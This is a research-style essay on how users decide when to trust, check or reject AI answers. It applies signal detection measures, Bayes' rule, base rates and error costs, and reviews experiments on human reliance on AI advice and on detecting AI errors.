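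*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives similar thresholds for readers of AI-assisted papers, and its model includes the option of ignoring a result. Checking a result is better than ignoring it only if the chance that it is correct exceeds the cost of a check divided by the value of a correct result. If a correct answer were worth only 2 units to B, he should check only answers with more than a 50% chance of being correct and ignore the 20 he trusts at 0.4.

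How much B gains over A depends heavily on the cost of an accepted error:

| Cost of an accepted error | A's lowest cost | B's lowest cost | B's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If errors do little harm, both should accept everything, even the answers that B distrusts. If errors are very harmful, both should check everything, since even B's better group contains too many errors. Discrimination is worth most in between. B's advantage is greatest at a cost of 5, the value in the running example, so that example is a favourable case for discrimination.

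In many professional uses, an error may be far worse than having to do five checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a short financial brief in which looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. A full check of the brief takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average once the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A reviewer who could tell sound briefs from faulty ones would save time only if fewer than 4.5% of the briefs that looked sound contained an error.

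Even when checking everything is the best policy, the AI may not be worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool is worth using under full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when a program copies fields out of a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. If A and C could answer each question themselves for 1 unit, checking all of the AI's answers would save them nothing, while B would still save 40 units.

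### How much people lose in practice

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on how people use AI advice, containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether an offender will be rearrested. The AI was correct 77% of the time. In most of the datasets it was a classifier trained to make one kind of prediction, and only one dataset, on news headlines, used a chatbot (ChatGPT 3.5).

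When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was correct. They rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The two acceptance rates are 0.34 and 0.20, which give a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. So people discriminated weakly and had a strong tendency to reject. (This is arithmetic on pooled estimates, so it is rough. For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues also had to infer the rates by comparing people who saw advice with others who didn't.)

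To work out what such behaviour costs, Berger and colleagues use a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser on yes-or-no questions:

accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*ah*

Here *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the AI's. The correct-acceptance rate *h* and the false-acceptance rate *f* cover only disagreements. The three terms represent the ways to end up with a correct decision:

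- The person and the AI are both right.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice.
- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the person takes its advice.

If both are wrong, so is the final decision. The formula assumes that the two make their errors independently.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a person alone is right 70% of the time. With the pooled rates above, the formula gives 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 75%. The advice helps her, but she would be right 80% of the time if she always took it. The following table shows her accuracy with better discrimination, less reluctance or both. The higher d′ is B's, although that was calculated from all his answers, not only the disagreements.

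| | d′ = 0.43 | d′ = 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| With *c* = 0.63 | 75% | 82% |
| With the best possible *c* | 80% | 86% |

With a d′ of 0.43, even the best *c* gives only 80.4%, hardly more than she would get by accepting all the advice. Discrimination this weak adds almost nothing when the AI is clearly better than the person and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a d′ of 1.53, she could gain 6 points over accepting everything, but she would lose 4 of those points if she were reluctant to take advice.

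Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not showing people the AI's advice. Instead, a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. When the researchers simulated this using judgements people had made without AI, it was more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

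They attribute the gain to both people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. The pooled rates suggest that reluctance matters more. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was correct and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a *c* of about −0.31. Its d′ is barely higher than for people who saw the advice, but its bias (*c*) is very different. In the example above, using the tiebreaker's rates would raise accuracy by 4.3 points, and changing *c* alone would account for 3.9 of those points.

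The tiebreaker needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average that is about 34 extra judgements per 100 cases, or roughly eight for each additional correct decision. It also did 11.89 points worse than AI advice in the cases where the AI was wrong, because people who judge independently often make the same mistakes as the AI. A hospital that worried mainly about missing the AI's errors might not want it, even though it gets more cases right overall. It also isn't much help to someone using a chatbot alone, who has no second person to ask.

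### Separating the two kinds of loss

Berger and colleagues describe people with d′ and *c*. Guo and colleagues, whose definitions of reliance level and discrimination loss came up earlier, measure instead how much each problem costs in correct decisions or money. They compare four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer, whichever is better.
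- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The *behavioural score* is what the person actually got.

*Reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. *Discrimination loss* is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the behavioural score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

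In the running example, suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the users' first answers always differ from the AI's, and the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right. The baseline is then 80 and the benchmark is 100.

| | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts all 100 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| A accepts a random 80 | 68 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B accepts 80 | 84 | 0 | 0.8 |

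When A switches from accepting everything to accepting a random 80, her reliance level becomes ideal, so her reliance loss disappears. But her total loss rises from 1 to 1.6, all of it discrimination loss. She had no discrimination loss when she accepted everything, because she wasn't choosing between cases. Her ability hasn't changed, so discrimination loss doesn't measure ability the way d′ does.

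Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that people had relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that they had, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

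The second, by Lai and Tan, is the source of the fake hotel review data mentioned earlier, where the AI was far more accurate than people. Always following the AI would have done better than participants did in every condition, and the benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, so there was little to gain from discrimination. Participants who were also told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped participants work out when the AI was likely to beat them. But the figure was the same for every review, and Lai and Tan found that people who saw it accepted the most advice. As the table shows, accepting more advice can reduce discrimination loss without improving discrimination.

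In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted rearrest. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's first.

These results depend on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. Almost every review or question is unique, so fitting this benchmark to the recorded outcomes comes close to giving it the right answers. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore be unavoidable. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases, and they report that their conclusions held.

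### When average trust is enough

Some decisions apply to all the answers at once, and for these a user only needs to know how accurate the AI is on average. Choosing between two AI systems is the clearest case. If a rival system were right 90% of the time, A could accept all its answers and lose 50 from the 10 errors. That is less than B loses with the original system, even with his skill at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A only has to know how often each system is right on the kind of question she asks.

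Users can make a good decision about whether to use a system at all without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people should rely on an imperfect alarm system if it distinguishes real problems from harmless events better than they do. Most studies find that people rely on such systems too little, so the person and system together often do worse than the system alone. People could correct this by judging the system's ability and their own more accurately, even if they got no better at recognizing false alarms.

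Trusting the AI the right amount on average can also be enough when a user could decide separately on each answer but would make the same choice every time. In the table above, this happens when accepting an error is less than about 1.7 times as bad as having to check an answer, or more than 10 times as bad. It also happens when a user knows so little about the subject that every answer looks equally good. That user should decide whether to accept everything or check everything based on the AI's accuracy and the stakes, and not reject the occasional answer on a hunch.

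## How do base rates change what a user's judgement means?

Suppose B starts using a different AI, or asks the same one different questions, but still accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. How often he is right to accept or reject an answer then depends on the base rate of errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers at four illustrative base rates, including the 20% from the running example.

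| Error rate | B accepts | False trust | B rejects | Rejections that are right | B's correct judgements | Correct judgements if he accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 650 (200 wrong) | 31% | 350 (300 wrong) | 86% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 800 (80 wrong) | 10% | 200 (120 wrong) | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| 5% | 875 (20 wrong) | 2.3% | 125 (30 wrong) | 24% | 88.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 895 (4 wrong) | 0.4% | 105 (6 wrong) | 6% | 89.7% | 99% |

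As the AI gets more accurate, B is more likely to be right when he accepts an answer and less likely to be right when he rejects one. When half the AI's answers are wrong, most of the answers he rejects are wrong, but when 1% are wrong, 99 of the 105 he rejects are correct.

These figures come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. At an error rate of 5%, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19 before B reads it. He rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, so he is six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 19, which is a 24% chance that an answer he rejects is wrong. For an answer he accepts, the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, and the chance that it is wrong is 2.3%.

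At that error rate, B judges 88.5% of the answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer unread would judge 95% correctly. B catches 30 of the 50 wrong answers but also rejects 95 correct ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, B's rejections do more good than harm only when more than half of them are right, which requires the AI's error rate to be above one in seven.

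His calibration also gets worse when the error rate changes. B gives 0.9 to the answers he accepts and 0.4 to the ones he rejects, and at an error rate of 20% both numbers are right. At 5%, the two groups are 98% and 76% correct, and his average trust is 11 points too low. At 50%, they are 69% and 14% correct, and his average trust is more than 22 points too high. His d′ and AUC are the same throughout. So a user can lose his calibration on a new set of questions even if he discriminates as well as before.

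### Where to set the cut-off

B is too strict for an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time. He can't change how well he recognizes errors, but he can require stronger signs of one before he rejects an answer.

Let *e* be the error rate, and let *R* be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. After reading an answer, B should accept it if the odds that it is correct are better than *R* to 1. By Bayes' rule, those odds are (1 − *e*)/*e* × *L*, where *L* is how many times more often correct answers make this impression than wrong ones do. So he should accept whenever *L* is greater than *R* × *e*/(1 − *e*). In the equal-spread model, the natural logarithm of *L* is d′ times the distance of the impression above the midpoint between the two averages. Since *c* is the position of the criterion relative to that midpoint, its best value is

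best c = ln[R × e/(1 − e)] / d′

With equal costs (*R* = 1) and B's d′ of 1.53, the formula gives these results:

| Error rate | Best *c* | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Gain over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% | 77.9% | 27.9 points |
| 20% | −0.90 | 95% | 55% | 85.1% | 5.1 points |
| 5% | −1.92 | 99.6% | 88% | 95.3% | 0.3 points |
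| 1% | −2.99 | 99.99% | 99% | 99.0% | under 0.01 points |

When 5% of the answers are wrong, B does best by rejecting about 10 in 1,000. Of those, 6 are wrong. He accepts the other 44 errors, so his skill gains him only 0.3 points.

B needs to know the error rate to find the best cut-off, so his average trust matters. If he believed that 20% of the answers were wrong when only 5% were, he would set *c* at −0.90 and judge 92.7% correctly, which is worse than the 95% he would get by accepting everything. If he believed 5% were wrong when 20% were, he would judge 82.2% correctly, instead of 85.1% with the best cut-off. Average trust affects where a user puts the cut-off, but discrimination limits how many answers he can judge correctly even with the best one.

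The result changes when accepting a wrong answer causes a large loss. The next table shows the total loss over 100 answers, with the error rate still at 5% and each rejected correct answer counted as a loss of 1.

| Cost of an accepted error | Accept everything | Reject everything | B's present rates | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 95 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| 19 | 95 | 95 | 47.5 | 42.1 |
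| 100 | 500 | 95 | 209.5 | 75.3 |

When accepting an error is 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, B's judgement halves the loss compared with accepting or rejecting everything. The best *c* is then zero, as it was with equal losses and half the answers wrong. The formula depends on the odds of an error multiplied by the ratio of the two losses, so the cut-off stays the same when the odds are 19 times lower and the ratio is 19 times higher.

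With his present rates, B does better than both blanket policies at a 5% error rate if an accepted error is between about 3 and 43 times as bad as a rejected correct answer. At a 1% error rate, the range is about 17 to 223. So an accurate AI doesn't make discrimination worthless, but the stakes have to be higher before a user gains anything by exercising it. (If rejecting an answer means checking it, the sums differ, as in the earlier tables on checking costs.)

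### When errors are rare, people miss more of them

In the first table, B behaves the same way however rare the errors are, but studies of visual search suggest that he might miss a larger share of them when they are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *prevalence effect*. For someone reviewing AI answers, the target is a wrong answer, and a miss is a wrong answer they accept.

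The extra misses come mostly from a change in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1–30% of trials contained a target and one in which 40–60% did. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardized difference (Hedges' *g*) of −1.80. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. This contrast is large, even though publication bias may have inflated the average shift in the criterion, since smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

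A shift of this kind can be correct, because under the formula for the best cut-off, searchers should also report fewer targets when targets are rare. By that formula, an ideal searcher with a d′ of 3 who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would miss 7%, 22% and 51% of the targets at the three rates in Wolfe's study. The real searchers' misses rose less steeply. The shift is dangerous because the two mistakes are not equally bad in most searches for rare things. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of breast cancer in North American screening at three or four per 1,000 women. At four per 1,000, a radiologist should have no bias towards "no cancer" if a missed cancer is about 249 times as bad as a false alarm.

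Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label medical images for training AI systems. The participants looked for blast cells, which are cancerous white blood cells, so the results concern rare medical findings and not AI errors. In one experiment, students classified images in blocks where they knew in advance that 10% showed blast cells. On average, they missed 51.1% of the blast cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students on each image raised the miss rate further. A majority vote improves judgements when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but the typical student was slightly more likely to miss a blast cell than to report it. An organization that adds reviewers to catch rare AI errors could have the same problem if the reviewers share a strong tendency to accept the AI's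 answers.

Their second study was a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Blast cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in other images on which people received feedback, and varied the share of blast cells among them. When that share was also 20%, people missed around 35–40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on around 10–15% of the normal cells. These rates are close to those of B, who misses 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. When half of the feedback images showed blast cells, people missed fewer blast cells in the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, although those images were no different. Their criterion seems to have depended on how common they expected blast cells to be.

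Expectations may also explain why the effect varies so much with feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without it, people who are not told the proportion may have little idea how rare the targets are. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that some classification experiments found the opposite effect, in which people applied a category more liberally when it became rare. A chatbot user seldom finds out straight away whether an answer was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rare errors would change her criterion. After many good answers, she might also start treating harmless oddities as mistakes.

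The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy. By contrast, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared.

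### Tests with unreliable advice

People may also miss more of a machine's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research suggesting that operators monitor highly reliable systems less closely. In one experiment it reviews, people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

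A more direct test gave a less clear result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles, and its information was accurate on 65% of the missions for some participants and 90% for others. After each mission, participants learned whether the advice had been right. Half of each group also saw how the adviser had calculated its scores.

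People trusted the 90% adviser more than the 65% adviser and made better and faster decisions with it. They rejected wrong advice from the 90% adviser less often, but only if they had seen the calculations, and the overall difference was not significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because the 90% adviser gave inaccurate information on only about 12 missions per person, and on some of those it still recommended the right vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which people accepted more wrong advice when the system was right 90% of the time than when it was right 70% of the time.

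*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested 577 participants with a generative AI whose error rate was set to 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used the AI less, as one would expect if they updated their average trust. The experiment didn't measure whether they could tell which answers were wrong.

Programmers' alertness to an AI's errors may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the overall error rate. But one AI user they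 had interviewed beforehand described a similar pattern, examining an AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job.

### What users make of a stated accuracy figure

A developer can give users the base rate by telling them how often an AI is right, for example that an assistant is 95% accurate. To use this figure well, users have to combine it with their own impression of each answer, which people are often bad at.

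*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes the best-known example, a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% of women have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, are real cancers. Many people, including physicians, give a much higher figure, an error psychologists call *base rate neglect*. They often confuse the share of cancers that the test detects with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

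Users of an AI could make the same mistake about their own doubts. B catches 60% of wrong answers, but the chance that an answer he doubts is wrong depends on the AI's error rate. It happens to be 60% as well when the error rate is 20%, but it is only 24% when the error rate is 5%. The same applies to software that flags suspicious answers. If it flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and 5% of all answers are wrong, about two-thirds of the answers it flags are correct. A user who reads "detects 90% of errors" might well assume that nearly every flagged answer is wrong.

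Stating the figures as counts, such as 8 women out of 107, makes the calculation easier. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* suggests using words such as "rarely" or "very often", which require no arithmetic. But words can be too vague for setting a cut-off. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 2% of respondents said that generative AI never makes mistakes, 18% said it rarely does, and 70% said it does sometimes, often or very often. Someone who says "sometimes" could mean 1% or 20%, and in the equal-cost example the best response to a doubtful answer differs greatly between those rates.

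Telling users an AI's true error rate can correct some of these beliefs. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect automated system is, possibly because they expect machines to be perfect and react strongly when one makes a mistake. Learning the error rate could help someone like B, who rejects too many answers from an accurate AI, by changing his cut-off, but it wouldn't show him which answers to reject.

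Telling users how accurate an AI is may also cause problems. Epping and colleagues' students knew that only 10% of the images showed blast cells, and they missed half of those images. Telling users that an AI is 99% accurate might similarly lead them to accept nearly everything, which is reasonable when mistakes do little harm but not when a single one could be very harmful. The 99% was also measured on a particular set of test questions. If a user's own questions are harder, she will set her cut-off for an error rate that is too low.

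### From the laboratory to daily use

In many experiments on AI advice, including Schemmer and colleagues', about half of the AI's answers are wrong. This is efficient because each participant sees enough errors for the researcher to estimate how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If users see far fewer errors in daily life, some of the results carry over much better than others.

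Discrimination should carry over best from one error rate to another. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had no consistent effect on d′, which supports this, although they studied visual search, not reading text. The percentage of correct decisions doesn't carry over. Suppose a participant with B's d′ has no response bias when half the answers are wrong. She accepts 78% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so she gets 78% of her decisions right, compared with 50% for accepting everything. If she behaved the same way at an error rate of 5%, she would still get 78% right, but accepting everything would get 95%. She would reject 250 of every 1,000 answers, and only 39 of those would be wrong.

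A change in the base rate can even make a user who seemed too trusting seem too suspicious. A participant who accepts 80% of all answers, right or wrong, looks gullible in an experiment where half are wrong, because she accepts 80% of the errors. If only 5% were wrong, she would accept 40 errors in 1,000 answers but reject 190 correct ones, so she would err more often by being too suspicious. A researcher can use Bayes' rule to convert acceptance rates from the laboratory to another base rate, as in the first table. This assumes that people's criterion for accepting an answer wouldn't change, which the prevalence effect gives reason to doubt.

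To get a set with 50% errors from an accurate AI, a researcher has to select wrong answers or make them up. These errors may also be easier or harder to recognize than the ones users normally see.

A related problem is that a user's judgement can become less useful as models improve. In the running example, B rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and accepts 8. Suppose a new version corrects the 12 he rejected and 3 of the 8 he accepted. The error rate falls to 5%, but B now accepts every wrong answer, and the only answers he rejects are correct. His false trust is 5.5%, not the 2.3% that the first table gives for this error rate. That is still better than the 10% he had with the old version, but his judgement no longer helps him avoid errors.

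Improvements plausibly remove conspicuous errors first, because developers and users notice them most easily and automatic tests can catch many of them in computer code. The remaining errors would then resemble the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed silent defects while feeling very confident. Yona and colleagues also expect better models to be harder to check. But the experiment compared types of error, not older and newer models, so it doesn't establish that the remaining errors become harder to notice as models improve. A new model could also get better at subtle points while still making an occasional obvious mistake, and its errors would then be easier to recognize.

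### Error rates by topic

Knowing the AI's error rate for each topic helps a user tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, which a single overall rate can't do. In the earlier example, the AI got 2 of 50 geography answers and 18 of 50 tax law answers wrong. A user who knows these rates has reason to trust a geography answer more than a tax law answer, even before reading either.

Knowing how accurate the AI is on each topic is more useful when B also has some ability to judge the answers. Suppose he accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones within each topic. Only 20% of the geography answers he rejects are wrong, compared with 77% of the tax answers he rejects. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, he should accept all the geography answers and use his judgement only on tax. He would then make 48 correct judgements on geography and 39.6 on tax,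 or 87.6 out of 100. Without the topic rates he makes 84, so they add 3.6 correct judgements even though his ability to judge answers within each topic is unchanged.

A can benefit too, even though every answer within a topic looks equally good to her. At the checking costs used earlier, she could check all the tax answers and accept all the geography answers for a total cost of 60, the same as B's total when he relied on his own judgement. If users can't judge the answers themselves, publishing accuracy by topic may help them more than publishing a more precise overall figure.

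The groups have to be large enough to measure, though. If a user checks 20 answers on a narrow topic where 5% are wrong, there is a 36% chance that she will find no errors. Broad topics are easier to measure but hide more variation, since "tax law" might include both simple questions about filing dates and hard ones about foreign trusts.

The content of an answer can also act as a topic. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people got advice from an AI while deciding whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, which tends to make a system diagnose dengue too often. Because dengue is much rarer than a cold, participants could have treated each dengue diagnosis with more suspicion, whatever the symptoms, but they don't seem to have done so. The unbalanced version made it harder for them to rely on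 the AI appropriately, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

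## How well do people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones?

B, the invented user who accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, has a d′ of 1.53. People in experiments have ranged from slightly worse than chance to somewhat better than B. They did best when they could look at the text the answer came from, and badly on exam and general-knowledge questions, where they had only the AI's explanation to judge by and sometimes held mistaken beliefs.

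### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from the text it produces. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Of these, 41 judged GPT-3.5 and 39 judged PaLM 2, both on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test with questions from high-school to professional level. The other 42 judged GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions and were told not to look anything up.

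Participants saw the default explanation each model gave when the researchers asked it to explain its answer. They saw no figure for the model's confidence.

The researchers recorded the model's confidence in each answer for their own use. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". They could then score the model's confidence and the participants' trust in the same way.

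| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of participants' trust | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| ECE of participants' trust | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of the model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUC the *discrimination gap*. It shows how much better the model's internal confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones than the confidence of people reading its explanations does. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well the two match the model's real accuracy, measured here by ECE.

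A model can have a small calibration gap and a large discrimination gap. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.024, meaning that participants' trust was nearly as well calibrated as the model's confidence, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three, at 0.189. A researcher who looked only at calibration would have concluded that people understood this model quite well.

Under the equal-spread model, d′ is √2 × z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32. In the running example, a user with this ability who accepted 80 of the 100 answers would accept between 14 and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, compared with 16 for someone choosing at random. B accepts 8.

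Participants' final answers fit this estimate. Those who judged multiple-choice questions also gave their own final answer, as did 120 people in a follow-up experiment with reworded explanations. Across both experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model was right on about half of all the questions, so people overrode it more often when it was wrong. These figures imply that they accepted about 86% of its correct answers and 78% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.29. But they seldom had a better answer, so overriding the model slightly lowered their scores.

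People had difficulty partly because of the explanations they read. A default explanation supports the answer and may give little sign of the model's uncertainty. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence in the follow-up experiment, people got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC of 0.59 therefore describes how well people do with default explanations, and isn't a fixed limit on their ability.

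The choice of questions also matters. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the set had more uncertain cases than an ordinary one. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the selected ones, so a participant who correctly expected 85% would have seemed 22 points too trusting. This can't explain the poor calibration for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). Both models are also old and far weaker than current ones, and their errors may be easier or harder to recognize than those of a 2026 model, so the exact AUC probably doesn't carry over.

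Letting people question a model may not be enough for them to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants gave the odds that a language model's guess was correct before and after interacting with the model. Their odds rose less when the guess was wrong, so they had some ability to tell wrong guesses from correct ones. Some participants got the model to contradict itself by probing it in different ways, which generally lowered their confidence in its answer. But the researchers found no evidence that participants were more accurate than the model alone.

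### Questions with surprising answers

People can also do worse than chance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 604 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and responses from a fictitious AI called Theta. The participants were light users of chatbots with no background in computer science. Theta was wrong on half the questions. Half of its responses, whether right or wrong, contained a contradiction, such as stating that a dive site is open to visitors and that diving there is banned.

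Participants chose the right answer about 67% of the time when Theta was correct, but only 25% of the time when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.82).

Most of the difference between 67% and 25% comes from people following Theta often. Someone who accepted three-quarters of its answers at random would be right 75% of the time when it was correct and 25% of the time when it was wrong. More surprisingly, people agreed with about 71% of Theta's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.29. (Agreeing with a correct answer is the same as being right, so the 71% and the 67% should match, but they are estimates from separate statistical models.) The difference in agreement fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), but an earlier study by Kim and colleagues with the same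 task found the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues suggest people may have started with wrong beliefs. The questions were meant to be outside common knowledge, and several have answers that few people would guess. According to the answer key, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench than to the surface of the Moon, and gorillas don't have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. On such questions, Theta's wrong answer would often have confirmed what a participant already thought. That would also explain why people were more confident, took less time and asked fewer follow-up questions when Theta was wrong.

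The best check would be to compare these results with those of people who answered without Theta, but the study had no such group. A simple calculation shows how low their accuracy would need to be. Suppose people go by their own belief on a share *q* of the questions and follow Theta on the rest, without judging its responses at all. If their own beliefs are right with probability *p*, they will be right

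- *qp* + (1 − *q*) of the time when Theta is correct, and
- *qp* of the time when it is wrong.

Setting these to 67% and 25% gives *q* ≈ 0.57 and *p* ≈ 0.43. So people who would be right 43% of the time on their own, slightly worse than a coin toss, could have produced these results. Wrong beliefs are therefore a plausible explanation, though the calculation doesn't prove they were the cause.

Participants agreed with contradictory responses less often (62%) than with consistent ones (85%). But their accuracy was 45% in both cases, because contradictions were just as common in correct responses as in wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction might well be a useful sign of error, so this reaction wasn't foolish. Still, the result shows that people can read critically and fail to tell right answers from wrong ones if the flaw they notice is unrelated to correctness.

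### When the source is at hand

People were much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they could consult the source document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which 162 people, recruited online, judged 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three research articles. The answers covered details such as where the study took place and what it found, and 70% were correct. One group could open and search the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and another saw an explanation written by an AI.

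One can calculate the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers from the reported overall accuracy and share of answers accepted. People with the whole article accepted about 91% of the correct answers and 26% of the wrong ones (d′ = 1.97). Those with the three paragraphs accepted 84% and 19% (d′ = 1.87). Both groups told correct answers from wrong ones better than B did.

The researchers also compared each group's total acceptance with the AI's accuracy, treating 70% as the appropriate level. By that standard, people with the whole article did almost perfectly, accepting 71.5% of the answers. But out of every 100 answers, they accepted about 8 wrong ones and rejected about 6 correct ones, and these mistakes nearly cancel out in the total. The group with the three paragraphs accepted only 64.7%, so it seemed too suspicious, although it accepted fewer wrong answers, about 6 in every 100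 answers overall.

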